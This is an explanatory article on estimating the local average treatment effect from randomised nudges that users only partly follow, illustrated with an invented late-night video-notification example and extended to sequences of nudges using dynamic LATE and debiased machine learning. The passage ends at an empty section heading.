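# Estimating the harm of recommendation nudges when users only partly follow them

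## How one randomised nudge reveals an effect on the people who follow it

Online platforms send users recommendations, notifications and reminders, which users sometimes follow and sometimes ignore. If a platform randomly chooses who receives such a nudge, a statistician can use the random assignment as an *instrumental variable*, a source of chance variation in what people do, to estimate how the behaviour affects them. In this kind of experiment, called an *encouragement design*, the experimenter randomises the encouragement and leaves the behaviour to each person. The result is an average effect only for the people whose behaviour the nudge changed.

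Suppose a video app picks half of its users at random and, at eleven in the evening, sends them a notification recommending a video. The next day it asks all its users to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10, and for simplicity we assume everybody answers. Z is 1 if the user got the notification and 0 otherwise. Uptake, D, is 1 if the user started watching the recommended video that evening and 0 otherwise. Y is the user's rating. An auditor wants to know whether the late viewing made people feel worse.

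### Why viewers and non-viewers make a bad comparison

Comparing nudged users who watched with those who did not can misstate the effect of watching, because the two groups may already have differed. People who tap on a video at eleven at night may be more tired, bored or lonely than other users, and many of them would have given a low rating with or without the video. Suppose 20% of nudged users watched and gave an average rating of 6.20, while the other 80% averaged 7.15, a gap of 0.95. If the viewers would have averaged 6.40 on an evening without the video, watching lowered their average by 0.20, and the other 0.75 of the gap was there beforehand.

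Adjusting for age or usual screen time helps only as far as the platform has recorded the differences that matter, and few platforms record loneliness. Percival's *Compliance bias in mobile experiments* describes the same problem with mobile game updates on Google's app store. When a developer offers a new version through a pop-up, the keenest players tend to install it first, some players never do, and a few people in the control group get it anyway. Anyone who compared updaters with non-updaters would mistake the players' existing enthusiasm for an effect of the new version.

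### Potential outcomes and types of user

Each user has two possible ratings for the day after, called *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is her rating if she watched the video, and Y(0) is her rating if she did not. The effect of watching, for her, is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both ratings for the same person, so researchers cannot measure the effect on an individual and estimate averages instead. Imbens (2014) recounts in *Instrumental Variables* that Jerzy Neyman used potential outcomes for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin extended them to studies without randomisation.

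Uptake also has two potential values. D(1) is what the user does if nudged, and D(0) is what she does if not. A *complier* watches if nudged and not otherwise. An *always-taker* watches either way, perhaps because she follows the channel and would have found the video herself. A *never-taker* watches in neither case. A *defier* watches if not nudged and doesn't watch if nudged. An analyst generally cannot tell which type a particular user is. A nudged user who watched could be a complier or an always-taker, and telling which would require knowing what she would have done that same evening without the nudge.

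### From the effect of sending to the effect of watching

The *intention-to-treat effect* (ITT) is the average effect of being sent the nudge, over everyone in the experiment, whether or not they act on it:

ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

Here E[Y | Z = 1] is the average rating among nudged users. The platform drew the two groups at random, so their mix of moods, habits and user types differs only by chance, and the difference in average ratings is an effect of the nudge.

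To get from sending to watching, split the ITT by type. It equals the nudge's average effect on each type, weighted by that type's share of users. For always-takers and never-takers the nudge changes nothing about what they watch. If it can affect wellbeing only by changing what people watch, those two types contribute zero. If there are no defiers either, a single term survives:

ITT = (share of compliers) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

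The share of compliers is easy to find. Among nudged users, compliers and always-takers watch; among the others, only always-takers do. Subtracting one uptake rate from the other leaves the compliers. Dividing the ITT by that difference gives the *local average treatment effect* (LATE), the average effect of uptake among compliers:

LATE = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

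Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved this result and named the quantity in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*. Statisticians say the LATE is *identified*, meaning that, given the assumptions, unlimited data on Z, D and Y would determine it exactly.

For example, if ratings average 7.00 without the nudge and 6.96 with it, the ITT is −0.04. If uptake is 20% with the nudge and 0% without, the LATE is −0.04 / 0.20 = −0.20. Comparing compliers' average ratings with and without the nudge gives the same figure. Never-takers can be identified in the nudged group, where they average 7.15. They also make up 80% of the control group, so they contribute 0.8 × 7.15 = 5.72 to its 7.00 average. Compliers, the other 20%, contribute the remaining 1.28, so they average 1.28 / 0.20 = 6.40 when they do not watch. Nudged compliers average 6.20, a difference of −0.20, whereas the naive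 comparison gives −0.95.

Change one number. Suppose 5% of the control group finds and watches the video unprompted, with everything else the same.

| | No uptake without the nudge | 5% uptake without the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| ITT | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Always-takers | 0% | 5% |
| Compliers | 20% | 15% |
| Never-takers | 80% | 80% |
| LATE | −0.20 | −0.27 |

The same total harm is now spread over fewer people, so the average harm per person is larger. The −0.27 applies to the 15% of users who watched because of the notification, not to the 5% who would have watched anyway, even though those in the nudged group watched the same video on the same night.

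Under *one-sided noncompliance*, users may ignore a nudge, but nobody can take the action without being nudged, so there are no always-takers. Everyone who watched was therefore nudged and would not have watched otherwise, which makes every viewer a complier. As Imbens and Angrist pointed out, the LATE, which is the average effect on compliers, then equals the average effect on everyone who was treated. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* examines a trial of colorectal cancer screening in which people in the control arm had no access to the screening. About 65% of the invited group attended, and all of them could be identified as compliers.

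With 5% always-takers, the equality no longer holds. Among nudged viewers, three quarters are compliers and one quarter are always-takers, and the experiment doesn't reveal the effect on always-takers. If watching has no effect on them, the average effect on nudged viewers is −0.20. If the effect on them is −1, the average is −0.45, and if it is +0.8, the average is zero. All of these fit the same data. One-sided noncompliance is therefore a valuable condition, but recommendations often violate it, for reasons a later section explains.

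### Where the method comes from

Economists used instrumental variables from the 1920s, at first to separate supply from demand in market data. The experimental version began in medicine. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) explains that in 1979 Marvin Zelen proposed assigning patients to a treatment at random before asking for their consent. Some patients then decline, so the trial compares groups in which not everyone accepted the treatment they were offered. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) addresses the equivalent problem in social programmes, where some people with a place never turn up. American policy evaluators still speak of the "Bloom correction", and *The Green Jobs and Health Care Impact Evaluation* (Peck, Litwok and Keele, 2016) describes it as the common way to estimate effects on participants.

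Bloom's case was limited to one-sided noncompliance. The 1994 theorem removed that restriction by assuming there are no defiers. According to Baker (2020), in *Latent class instrumental variables and the monotonicity assumption*, Stuart Baker and Karen Lindeman introduced the same assumption independently. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) connected the economists' method to potential outcomes and to the compliance types above.

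In the standard teaching example, McDonald, Hiu and Tierney nudged randomly chosen physicians with a letter that reminded them of the coming flu season and encouraged them to vaccinate their patients. Imbens reanalysed the records of 2,861 patients. About 19% would have had the vaccine regardless, 69% would not have had it in either case, and 12% were compliers. The rate of flu-related hospitalisation was 1.5 percentage points lower among patients whose physicians got the letter, which implies a LATE of −12.5 points. Its standard error is 9 points, so the experiment could not rule out that the vaccine had no effect on compliers. When compliers are few, a modest ITT implies a large LATE, and the uncertainty grows too.

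Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* (2023) recommends this method when a control group without the feature is impossible or undesirable, for instance because everybody already has the feature. The company can leave the feature on for all users, show a banner for it to a randomly chosen half, and divide the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the difference in use. The account adds that Spotify often wants to know how heavier listening affects other outcomes, and that it cannot assign people to listen more but could use an encouragement as an instrument for listening. It contains no results from any particular test. It shows that analysts at a large platform understand the design and recommend it, but not how often they apply it or whether they have ever applied it to wellbeing.

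### What has to hold

Five assumptions stand behind the formula, and they differ a good deal in how much trouble they cause.

The platform can guarantee *random assignment*. If there is no interference between users, this is enough to make the ITT a causal effect, but not the LATE. The difference is easy to miss because both are computed from the same randomised experiment.

*Relevance* requires that the nudge change uptake, which an analyst can check directly. In practice the change also has to be large, because a small complier share makes the LATE estimate imprecise. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a research network of political scientists, gives the uncertainty in the LATE as roughly the uncertainty in the ITT divided by the complier share. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the app needs about 39,000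 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an ITT of −0.04 at the 5% significance level. If a weaker notification changed uptake for only 5% of users, and viewing harmed them by the same 0.20 points, the ITT would be −0.01 and the app would need about 630,000 answers in each group.

The *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that the nudge affects wellbeing only through uptake, is usually the hardest to defend. A phone that buzzes at eleven at night may irritate or wake a person who has no interest in the video. If the buzz lowers never-takers' wellbeing by 0.05 of a point on average, they account for 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is the whole of the ITT, and watching the video did no harm. If it lowers their wellbeing by 0.01 of a point, the LATE shrinks from −0.20 to −0.16. Spotify recommends this sort of sensitivity calculation and acknowledges that a more insistent banner increases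 uptake but is also more likely to affect people in some other way.

One remedy is a placebo. EGAP describes an experiment by Gerber and colleagues on automated phone calls urging people to vote, in which a further group got calls urging them to recycle. The video app could likewise send its control group a neutral notification at eleven. Both groups would then get the buzz, so comparing them would not measure its effect, including any harm that an auditor may well want to count.

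The definition of uptake also matters. *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1998) showed that the usual correction typically fails if dropouts received part of the programme before leaving. If the app had counted only users who finished the video, someone who gave up after twenty minutes would have been recorded as untreated, and her lost sleep would have entered the formula as an effect of the nudge on a non-viewer. Counting uptake from the moment the video starts avoids this, but the estimate then averages over people who watched for very different lengths of time.

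Violations of the assumptions can sometimes be detected in the data. In the flu experiment, if the assumptions hold, the share of patients who were both vaccinated and hospitalised should be at least as large in the letter group as in the other group, because the letter can only add to the number vaccinated. The share was slightly smaller in the letter group, at 2.11% compared with 2.16%, but the difference is well within chance. Passing such a check proves little, since many violations would not show up in the data.

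*Monotonicity* means that the nudge never makes anyone less likely to take the action, so there are no defiers. A user who was about to open the app might violate this assumption by seeing the notification, noticing the time and putting the phone away. Suppose 10% of users are compliers who each lose 0.2 of a point by watching, and 5% are defiers who each lose 0.4. Averaged over all users in the experiment, the nudge causes a loss of 0.02 of a point among compliers and prevents an equal loss among defiers. The ITT and the estimated LATE are therefore both zero, although watching harms everyone who does it. Imbens notes that the distortion is minor when defiers are few compared with compliers, and it vanishes if watching affects everyone equally. Incentives and reminders mostly push people one way, but an experiment that sent everyone a notification and randomised which of two videos it recommended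 would push people both ways, because some users would watch only the first video and others only the second.

The last assumption is *no interference*, which means that one user's nudge or uptake does not change another user's outcome. It fails if nudged viewers forward the video to friends in the control group, or keep a partner awake. Spotify gives sharing features as one reason to choose an encouragement design, since everyone then has the feature and no one receives a link that doesn't open. The design does not rule out interference, though, because a banner shown to one user can still change what her friends do.

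### Three harms an auditor might mean

"How harmful is this notification?" has more than one meaning, and the example supplies different numbers for different readings.

An auditor may want to know the harm of *sending the nudge*, which is the ITT, −0.04 per user. This includes irritation, interrupted sleep and every other way the notification affects users, and estimating it does not require the exclusion restriction or monotonicity. It is close to the right quantity for a regulator deciding whether to forbid notifications after ten o'clock.

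She may instead want the harm of *the viewing that the nudge causes*, which is the LATE of −0.20 per complier. Across ten million nudged users, both figures give a total loss of 400,000 points of wellbeing, averaged over either all ten million users or the two million compliers. People can still react to the figures differently, because an average loss of 0.04 looks negligible on a ten-point scale, while a loss of 0.20 for one user in five, from one video, may not.

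Neither the ITT nor the LATE measures the harm of the product as a whole. A never-taker for this notification may spend three hours a day on the app for other reasons. The experiment compares an evening with a notification to an evening without one, and the app, its recommendations and the user's other habits around it are present in both. Because the experiment did not randomise use of the app, an auditor would be wrong to report a LATE of −0.20 as the harm of the app, and a company would be wrong to cite a tiny ITT from one notification as proof that its product is safe.

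Spotify similarly distinguishes a feature from its entry points, and suggests multiplying the LATE by the share of people who use the feature to get its total impact. This works in the one-sided example, where −0.20 × 20% gives −0.04. With 5% always-takers, the result is −0.27 × 20%, or about −0.05. That is correct only if watching has the same effect on always-takers as on compliers, and the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

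### Is an effect on compliers worth knowing?

Some eminent economists think the LATE is the wrong thing to estimate. Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, quotes Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." Deaton's complaint is that researchers should decide what they want to know and then find a way to estimate it, whereas here the choice of instrument determines which people the answer is about. He compared the practice to searching where the light is good, except that these researchers control the lamp, let it shine wherever it happens to, and then announce that they have found what they were looking for. Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV with structural models*, object on similar grounds, holding that researchers should choose estimators for their ability to answer well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions.

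Imbens conceded that instrumental variables are second best and that the compliers are often not the group anyone set out to study. But he thinks researchers should still report the effect on compliers and say plainly who is missing, just as they would if a medical trial had enrolled only men. Saying more about the other types requires additional assumptions, which are usually less credible, and readers should be able to see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

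The video experiment can only put wide bounds on the average effect for all users. Never-takers didn't watch the video, so their average rating after watching it could be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the average effect on all users could be anywhere from −5.76 to +2.24. These bounds are valid but almost uninformative. Imbens constructed two hypothetical drug trials with identical bounds on the average effect, from a quarter fewer survivors to a quarter more. The drug lowered survival among compliers by an eighth in one trial and raised it by an eighth in the other, but a decision-maker who saw only the bounds would treat the two drugs alike.

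The force of Deaton's objection depends on why the instrument was chosen. The letter to doctors was a device for studying the vaccine, and no one is particularly interested in the patients whose doctors happened to respond to it. Imbens contrasts this with the Vietnam draft lottery, which economists have used to estimate the effect of military service on earnings. If the purpose is to compensate men who served only because of the draft, the compliers are the people of interest. A platform's notification is more like the draft than the letter. The platform sends it to change what people do, and the compliers are the users whose behaviour it changed, so the effect on them is the right one for an audit of that notification to estimate.

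Each nudge has its own compliers, so the group changes when the auditor moves on to another notification. A user who ignores a recommendation for a cookery video may follow one for a football match. *Profiling compliers and noncompliers for instrumental variable analysis with covariates* sets out how to estimate the compliers' average characteristics without identifying any of them. In the example with 5% uptake in the control group, the viewers in that group are all always-takers, so analysts can measure the always-takers' average age directly. They can then remove the always-takers' contribution from the average age of nudged viewers to get the compliers' average age. If the compliers are mostly teenagers, the estimate of −0.27 may be less reliable for a notification aimed at pensioners.

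Deaton also complained that this style of research lets people avoid thinking about how and why things work, and the defence against that complaint is weaker. A LATE of −0.20 could come from lost sleep, from something upsetting in the video, or from missing a conversation the user would otherwise have had. A curfew on notifications would help with lost sleep, but not with an upsetting video the user sees at noon.

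## What a sequence of nudges can identify

Platforms rarely send only one notification. A user who watches the video recommended on Monday is likely to get another recommendation on Tuesday, because the platform has learned that she responds. *Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects* (Sojitra and Syrgkanis, 2024; revised May 2025) extends the single-nudge method to such sequences. In one of its examples, a clothing brand sends customers several discounts over time. Few customers redeem any given discount, so one more discount has a small average effect on sales, but the brand wants to know whether the effect is large among the customers who redeem it.

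### Two evenings

The video app from the previous section can now send each user a notification on two evenings, Monday and Tuesday. Before Monday, it has a record of her, S₀, with her age, usual screen time and last week's mood ratings. At eleven on Monday evening, it either sends her a notification (Z₁ = 1) or does not (Z₁ = 0), and she either starts the recommended video that evening (D₁ = 1) or does not (D₁ = 0). By Tuesday afternoon, the app has new information about her, S₁, such as a new mood rating and the time she closed the app. That evening, it either sends a second notification or does not (Z₂), and she either starts Tuesday's video or does not (D₂). On Wednesday, she rates her wellbeing, Y, from 0 to 10.

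A pair of digits describes the two evenings, so (1,0) means Monday but not Tuesday. D(1,0) is what a user would do if the app nudged her on Monday only. Y(1,0) is the rating she would give on Wednesday if she *watched* on Monday only. Y(D(1,1)) is her rating if the app nudged her on both evenings and she then chose whether to watch on each.

### Why an adaptive platform breaks a simple comparison

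Suppose the app flips a fair coin for each user on Monday to decide whether to nudge them, and 20% of the users it nudges watch the video. On Tuesday it nudges 80% of Monday's viewers and 20% of everybody else. Of the users nudged on Monday, 16% watched and are nudged again (0.2 × 0.8), and another 16% didn't watch and are nudged again (0.8 × 0.2). Monday's viewers are therefore half of the users nudged on both days, though they were only a fifth of the users nudged on Monday.

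Monday's viewers are also less happy to begin with. If everyone got both nudges, for example, Monday's viewers would average 6.10 and the other users 7.10, for an overall mean of 0.2 × 6.10 + 0.8 × 7.10 = 6.90. The users who actually got both nudges average 6.60, because half of them are Monday's viewers. Users who got neither average 7.00. An analyst who compared these two groups would report a loss of 0.40, but the true effect of sending both nudges is a loss of 0.10.

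A single regression that adjusts for everything the app knew before it sent Tuesday's nudge, including Tuesday's mood, corrects for the selection but can leave out some of the harm from Monday's video. If that video kept someone up late and lowered her mood on Tuesday, her low mood is part of the harm, but the regression compares her with people whose mood was equally low that day.

### The assumptions

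Sojitra and Syrgkanis carry the single-nudge assumptions over to each evening in turn.

*Sequential ignorability* means that, among users with the same recorded history, only chance decides who gets the nudge. For every nudge sequence z = (z₁, z₂):

{Y(D(z)), D(z)} ⊥ Z₁ | S₀

{Y(D₁, D₂(Z₁, z₂)), D₂(Z₁, z₂)} ⊥ Z₂ | S₀, S₁, Z₁, D₁

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among users who share". The platform may favour any users, as long as it logs every variable that influences the choice. If its ranking model uses typing speed and the analysts' data omit it, the assumption may fail even though the platform believes it ran a valid experiment.

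*Overlap* means that every history leaves some chance of each nudge decision:

Pr(Z₁ = z₁ | S₀) > 0 and Pr(Z₂ = z₂ | S₀, S₁, Z₁, D₁) > 0

A humane-sounding rule such as "never notify anyone who rated today below 3" violates the positivity assumption, so there would be no data on how a second notification affects people who are having a bad day.

*Relevance* means that nudges raise uptake on each evening, whatever the history:

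E[D₁(1) − D₁(0) | S₀] > 0 and E[D₂(Z₁, 1) − D₂(Z₁, 0) | S₀, S₁, Z₁, D₁] > 0

The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that nudges affect a user's mood and wellbeing only through whether she watches the videos. Tuesday's state is therefore S₁(D₁, S₀) and the final rating is Y(D₁, D₂, S₀, S₁), with no Z in either. Monday's notification may still change how she responds to Tuesday's, since second-evening uptake can depend on both nudges. The assumption can therefore still hold if she learns to ignore notifications, but it fails if the notifications themselves annoy her.

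*One-sided noncompliance* rules out watching on an evening without a nudge on that evening:

D₁(z₁) ≤ z₁ and D₂(z₁, z₂) ≤ z₂

This condition also rules out defiers, so the method does not have to assume monotonicity separately. The clothing brand can enforce the condition, because nobody can redeem a discount that the brand did not offer. A video app cannot enforce it if users can find the video by searching. As with a single nudge, the method assumes no interference between users.

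### Theorem 1 and the step that needs one-sided noncompliance

The *when-to-treat effect* is the effect of watching on one evening only, among users who comply when nudged on that evening only. For Monday it is

τ₁₀ = E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | D(1,0) = (1,0)]

and τ₀₁ is its counterpart for Tuesday. The *mixture effect* is the average effect of whatever viewing a nudge sequence produces, among users who respond at least once:

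β₁₁ = E[Y(D(1,1)) − Y(0,0) | D(1,1) ≠ (0,0)]

Theorem 1 expresses all of these as ratios, much like the LATE:

τ₁₀ = (E[Y(D(1,0))] − E[Y(D(0,0))]) / Pr(D(1,0) = (1,0))

β₁₁ = (E[Y(D(1,1))] − E[Y(D(0,0))]) / (1 − Pr(D(1,1) = (0,0)))

The proof is short. Imagine sending everyone both nudges, and compare each user's rating with the one she would have given had she watched on neither evening. Users who ignore both nudges watch nothing, so by the exclusion restriction their difference is zero. Averaged over all users, the difference is therefore the share who respond at least once multiplied by the average effect on them:

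E[Y(D(1,1)) − Y(0,0)] = Pr(D(1,1) ≠ (0,0)) × β₁₁

Y(0,0), the rating after two evenings without the videos, is difficult to identify because the platform cannot stop people from watching. It can only withhold the nudges, and the rating it then observes is Y(D(0,0)). Under one-sided noncompliance, nobody watches without a nudge, so D(0,0) = (0,0) for everyone and the two ratings are equal. Substituting Y(D(0,0)) for Y(0,0) and dividing by the share of responders gives the formula.

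Under the same assumption, the mixture effect is a when-to-treat effect if the app sends only one nudge. A user nudged on Monday alone either watches on Monday or watches nothing, so "responded at least once" and "complied exactly" describe the same people. A user nudged on both evenings can respond on both, on Monday only or on Tuesday only, and the ratio averages over all three responses.

### Recovering the mean outcome under a nudge sequence

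The formulas still need E[Y(D(z))], the mean rating if the app sent sequence z to everyone. An adaptive platform never did that, but nested averages recover it:

E[Y(D(z))] = E[ E[ E[Y | S₀, S₁, D₁, Z = z] | S₀, Z₁ = z₁ ] ]

We can read it from the inside out, with z = (1,1) and the adaptive app above. The innermost average is the mean rating, for each history up to Tuesday afternoon, among users who got both nudges. For simplicity, suppose the only relevant history is whether the user watched on Monday. The mean is then 6.10 for users who watched and 7.10 for those who didn't. Because Tuesday's nudge was random within each history, users with the same history who did not get it would have had the same mean rating if they had.

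The middle average weights these means by how often each history occurs after a Monday nudge, 20% and 80%, which gives the correct 6.90 instead of 6.60. With richer records, the analyst does this separately for each starting record S₀, and the outermost average weights the results by how common each record is among all users.

The inner average uses Tuesday's mood as a predictor, and the middle average then averages over the Tuesday moods that Monday's nudge produces. The estimate therefore includes the harm Monday's nudge does by worsening Tuesday's mood, which the single regression leaves out.

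Sequential ignorability and overlap are enough to identify the mean rating under any nudge sequence, and therefore the sequence's intention-to-treat effect. Replacing the rating with an indicator for a viewing pattern gives the share of users who would follow that pattern, so the same procedure also gives the denominators.

### The example in numbers

Here are invented results for the two evenings, after the nested averages have removed the platform's adaptive choices:

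| Nudges sent to everyone | Mean wellbeing | Change from no nudges | Respond at least once | Average effect on responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | | 0% | |
| Monday only | 6.96 | −0.04 | 20% | −0.20 |
| Tuesday only | 6.95 | −0.05 | 25% | −0.20 |
| Both | 6.90 | −0.10 | 30% | −0.33 |

When the app sends both nudges, 12% of users watch on both evenings, 8% on Monday only and 10% on Tuesday only. The other 70% never watch. The mixture effect is −0.10 / 0.30 = −0.33.

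The figure of −0.33 is a weighted average of the effects on three groups of responders: those who watched on both evenings (weight 0.40), only on Monday (0.27) and only on Tuesday (0.33). It is therefore not the harm of watching on both evenings. If each person who watched once lost 0.20, those who watched twice must have lost about 0.53 each. But the table does not show that the one-evening viewers lost 0.20. Monday's −0.20 is an average over everyone who responds to a lone Monday nudge, and the 8% who watch on Monday and then ignore Tuesday's nudge may differ greatly from the rest of that group. Identifying the effect of watching every time, the *always-treat effect*, requires a further assumption, which the next section examines.

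The mixture effect is still useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow the two-notification schedule, because it measures what the schedule does to the people whose behaviour it changes. The two nudges may also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. In the table, they produce 45 viewings per 100 users and a combined loss of 0.09 when sent separately, but only 42 viewings and a loss of 0.10 when sent together. Repeated viewing may do extra harm, or the schedule may reach more vulnerable people on the second evening.

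The two figures of −0.20 average over different users, so they don't show that Monday's video and Tuesday's video are equally harmful. The first covers the 20% of users who respond to a nudge on Monday alone, and the second covers the 25% who respond to a nudge on Tuesday alone. Suppose light sleepers lose 0.30 from watching on Monday and 0.35 from watching on Tuesday, while sound sleepers lose 0.10 and 0.15. Tuesday's video is then more harmful for everyone, but both averages are −0.20 if light sleepers are half of Monday's compliers and a quarter of Tuesday's.

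We cannot tell from the experiment how much the two groups overlap, because no user experiences both a week with only a Monday nudge and the same week with only a Tuesday nudge. The 12% who watch twice when nudged on both days are not a measure of the overlap either, because Monday's nudge, or watching the video, may have changed how they responded on Tuesday.

An auditor can reduce some of the ambiguity by looking at smaller groups. Sojitra and Syrgkanis prove that the same effects are identified for users with a given starting record, so an auditor can estimate Monday's and Tuesday's effects separately for teenagers who already sleep badly. The compliers on the two evenings may still differ in ways the record does not capture.

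### Estimating the effects with machine learning

A real platform records hundreds of facts about each user, and hardly any two users share a complete history, so analysts cannot calculate the inner averages separately for each history. Sojitra and Syrgkanis predict them with *debiased machine learning*, which uses flexible prediction models without letting the models' errors distort the final estimate. An analyst would estimate the mean rating with both nudges as follows.

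1. Divide the users into five groups. Fit each model on four groups and apply it to the fifth, rotating until every user has predictions from models that never saw her data.
2. Train a model to predict Wednesday's rating from everything known by the time of Tuesday's nudge, together with the nudge itself. Use it to predict each user's rating with Tuesday's nudge switched on.
3. Train a second model to predict those predictions from the starting record and Monday's nudge. Switch Monday's nudge on and average over all users.
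4. Correct the average with the models' observed errors, giving more weight to users whose nudge sequence was unlikely for someone with their history.
5. Repeat the procedure for the sequence with no nudges and for the share of responders. Subtract the means and divide by the share.

In symbols, each user contributes

f₁(S₀, 1) + a₁ × [f₂(H₂, 1) − f₁(S₀, Z₁)] + a₂ × [Y − f₂(H₂, Z₂)]

H₂ is the history before Tuesday's nudge, f₂ is the model from step 2 and f₁ is the model from step 3. The weight a₁ is 1 / Pr(Z₁ = 1 | S₀) for users nudged on Monday and zero for the rest. The weight a₂ is 1 / [Pr(Z₁ = 1 | S₀) × Pr(Z₂ = 1 | H₂)] for users nudged on both evenings and zero for the rest. In the adaptive example, a Monday viewer who got both nudges has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5, and a non-viewer who got both has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10. These two groups are the same size, so the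 weights restore the true proportions of 20% viewers and 80% non-viewers.

The correction in step 4 matters because machine-learning models shrink their predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, which would otherwise bias the result. With the correction, the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the prediction models and the errors in the weights, so moderate errors in both have little effect. The weights are known exactly if the platform logged the probabilities it used to randomise, but researchers working from observational data have to estimate them. The spread of the users' corrected contributions gives a confidence interval in the usual way.

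Sojitra and Syrgkanis tested the estimator on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Each simulated person has a hidden trait that raises both uptake and the outcome. The chance of a nudge depends on the person's current state, which makes the nudging adaptive. Nobody can act without a nudge, and on average about 70% of nudged people do. The researchers varied the number of people and the number of recorded state variables, and ran each setting 100 times. They used lasso, a form of linear regression that discards unhelpful variables, for the predictions and penalised logistic regression for the probabilities. They kept every estimated nudge probability at or above 1% to prevent a few people from dominating the result.

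The table gives the typical size of the error (the root-mean-square error) and, in brackets, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect. That share should be about 95%.

| Effect and sample size | 10 variables | 100 variables | 500 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period only, 2,000 people | 0.205 (94%) | 0.254 (91%) | 0.406 (80%) |
| First period only, 5,000 people | 0.161 (87%) | 0.159 (94%) | 0.166 (94%) |
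| Second period only, 2,000 people | 0.136 (96%) | 0.136 (97%) | 0.182 (96%) |
| Second period only, 5,000 people | 0.079 (96%) | 0.093 (95%) | 0.098 (91%) |

Acting in the second period raises the simulated outcome by exactly 1, so errors of 0.08 to 0.18 are respectable. The intervals clearly fail for the first-period effect with 2,000 people and 500 variables, where one in five misses the true value. Sojitra and Syrgkanis describe coverage with 5,000 people as approximately correct throughout. That is a little generous, because coverage is 87% in a case that ought to be easy, and chance alone would move a figure based on 100 runs by only about two percentage points.

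They also tried estimating the probabilities with gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method. In the hardest case, this reduced the typical error from 0.406 to 0.296 but raised the bias from 0.038 to 0.182. Coverage went from 80% to 79%, so the intervals were no more trustworthy despite the smaller error.

The simulation tests the arithmetic under favorable conditions. One-sided noncompliance holds by construction, and uptake has the same effect on everyone, so it does not matter who complies. The simulated effects are also much larger than those a wellbeing audit is likely to find. The single-notification example needed about 39,000 answers in each group to detect a change of 0.04 in mean wellbeing.

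### Fourteen nights

Sojitra and Syrgkanis prove that the results extend to any number of periods. With fourteen nights of possible nudges, the data in principle identify the effect of watching on any one night alone and the mixture effect of any sequence. Each night adds a layer to the nested averages.

In practice, very few users get any particular sequence of nudges. If the app flips a fair coin for each user each night over 14 nights, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely sequences. A when-to-treat effect for the fifth night compares two of them, a nudge on that night only and no nudges at all. With a million users, about 61 would get each. If a fifth of them respond, the estimate of the effect of watching on the fifth night depends on about a dozen viewers. Comparing the raw averages of two such groups with 39,000 answers in each would take about 640 million users. Good prediction models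 reduce the noise by using data from people who had other sequences, but this makes the estimate depend more on the models.

This problem begins to appear in the simulations. With 2,000 people and 10 variables, the typical error for the first-period effect rises from 0.205 with two periods to 0.563 with three.

Adaptive nudging makes some sequences far rarer. Suppose the app continues to nudge only 20% of those who did not watch the night before. Someone who never watches then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.2¹³, or about 1 in 2.4 billion, of being nudged fourteen nights in a row. Overlap holds because the chance is not zero, but there may be nobody who never watches and is nudged every night. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) distinguishes between sequences with zero probability, whose effects cannot be identified, and sequences with a probability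 close to zero, which can inflate the variance until the estimate is useless.

A different problem with the mixture effect is that it can be almost the same as the intention-to-treat effect. This would happen if every user independently had a 20% chance of responding each night, because 96% of users nudged on all fourteen nights would respond at least once. The mixture effect would also combine all 16,383 viewing patterns that include at least one video, from people who watched one video to people who watched fourteen.

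*Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) proposes an estimator that gives less weight to sequences that are very rare for people with a given history. This stabilises the estimate, but the result then depends most on users for whom the sequence was common, who may not be the users an auditor is worried about.

If the auditor has any say in the experiment, changing it is a better remedy. *Longitudinal Adaptive Experimental Design for Learning Multiple Target Estimands* (2026) requires the design to give support to the sequences under evaluation. The app could assign a third of its million users to no nudges, a third to a nudge on the fifth night only and a third to a nudge every night, with about 333,000 people on each schedule. This experiment would provide no data on the other 16,381 sequences, but that is a small loss if no one needs to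 evaluate them.

The auditor could also estimate the effect of one night's nudge, which is easier. In a *micro-randomised trial*, an experimenter randomises each person anew at every point where an intervention is possible. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) describes the usual target of these trials, the *excursion effect*, which is the expected difference in a short-term outcome between delivering and withholding the intervention at one moment, given the person's availability and recent history. With fair coins, the million users split into two groups of about 500,000 on each of the fourteen nights, whatever happened on the other nights.

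An excursion effect is an effect of sending a notification. If the exclusion restriction and one-sided noncompliance hold that night, dividing this effect by uptake gives the effect of watching on that night's compliers, as in the single-nudge experiment. But this is the effect of one more video amid the app's usual notifications, measured soon afterwards. It does not identify the effect of one video in a fortnight with no other notifications, or the effect of fourteen nights of notifications on a person by the end.

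### Other routes and their price

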